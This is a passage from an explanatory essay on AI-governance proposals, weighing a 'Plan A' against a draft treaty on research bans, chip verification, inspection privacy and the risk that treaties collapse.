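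Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the public could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, and that governments would then discuss what they disliked and might ban it. When a reader asked for laws against sharing AI discoveries, an author at the AI Futures Project replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but did not rule them out if political support appeared. Plan A therefore restricts speech less than the treaty does, but it also protects trade secrets less. A strict libertarian would object both to the treaty's limits on what researchers can say and to Plan A's requirement that companies disclose their research.

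### The widening net

Scher and colleagues defend the research ban by projecting how much algorithms could improve. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 81 times fewer after four years. A group of 16 H100s, which the draft does not restrict, could then train such a model in about nine days instead of two years. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to a fifth of one chip, less computing power than a top gaming graphics card.

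Scher and colleagues write that any "non-draconian" system of verification could survive only a few years of continued AI research, because ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. The rules would then reach into people's homes. They propose banning the research so that governments never have to inspect gaming computers. Critics who say that chip controls lead to a surveillance state are therefore right about what could happen if governments kept the controls and let the research continue.

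Alexander sees the same problem. He writes that completely stopping AI from getting cheaper "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions", and he prefers to finish the plan within a decade or two. Plan A would slow the discovery of better algorithms and rely more on adding chips, which inspectors can count. A deadline makes the plan safer for liberty, but only if governments keep to it. If researchers had not learned to align AI by 2040, governments would have to choose between allowing a dangerous technology and expanding surveillance.

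Waiting for better evidence before accepting strong controls could make the eventual controls more invasive. Alexander reassures those who want to wait that nobody expects governments to adopt Plan A before 2028 or 2029, when the danger should be clearer. Buterin suggests agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, because people have ignored many supposed red lines. Meanwhile, chips spread and become harder to trace. Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them, which would be more invasive. Leading laboratories already use AI in much of their research, so a treaty that controls only training may already be out of date.

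### What inspectors can check today

Whether governments could enforce strong controls without prying depends partly on technology. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, either by controlling the movement of chips or by changing their design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a company had used, or what kind of training it had done, without revealing the company's secrets. Auditors might also be able to test a model without getting a copy of it.

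Most of the verification tools do not yet exist in a form that would convince a hostile government. Scher and colleagues say intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with 10,000 or more advanced chips from their size and electricity use, but that finding groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare them with a register, but they cannot verify from a distance what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that good on-chip mechanisms are two to five years away, with weaker versions possible in months, and that existing chips might take another year or two to modify. Alexander thinks monitoring equipment for data centers could be ready in one or two years.

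Until privacy-preserving inspection technology works well, inspectors would need to be in the building and see a great deal. For medium-sized training runs, the draft treaty gives them supervised access to all the code and data, and its commentary acknowledges that the data may include health and banking records. The treaty requires logs and forbids inspectors to remove any data, but if a hospital trained a model on patient records, foreign officials would still be able to see them. Anyone who wants strong controls without a surveillance state therefore has reason to fund this technology now, since the same inspections would be much less intrusive if it worked well.

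### When governments keep only half the plan

Alexander fears that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the end of open-weight models, and drop the parts that spread it, such as the duty to publish research. This is a serious danger because the two parts have different supporters. Security agencies would like the ban but not the duty to publish, and AI companies would have billions of dollars at stake in keeping their methods secret. One of the plan's authors made the problem worse by telling a reader that full research transparency was not essential to it. Without something close to full transparency, the argument that Plan A spreads power is much weaker.

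A law could end the ban on open-weight models automatically if companies stopped publishing their research, and a treaty could let any member country send inspectors, not just the two strongest. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it has no real procedure for making decisions and mainly lets the United States and China use their power with better information. The draft treaty has the same problem. Both countries hold vetoes and other members have little say, so people in smaller countries would live under rules they could not change or escape.

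One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks governments would go further and take over the AI companies, arguing that no president who believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The project denies that it wants nationalization, but a takeover would be much easier for a government that knew the location of every chip and could switch each one off.

Drastic measures could also cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. An airstrike on a nuclear-armed country might start a war, though Yudkowsky thinks North Korea would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Gathering chips in a few places makes them easier to destroy in a crisis. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage because it deters cheating, but it could also tempt a nervous government to strike first. If the agreement collapsed, countries could restart the race with all the chips they had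 built in the meantime. Alexander notes that New START, the last major nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent without a treaty, 4 percent if a treaty holds, and 15 percent if it collapses into a sudden race. Suppose also that enforcing the treaty adds a 1 percent chance of a disastrous war. If the treaty has a 30 percent chance of collapse, the total risk is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 + 1, or 8.3 percent, so the treaty helps a little. If the chance of collapse is 50 percent, the total is 10.5 percent, and the world would be safer without the treaty. The treaty lowers the total risk only if its chance of collapse is below about 45 percent, without counting the liberty it takes away.
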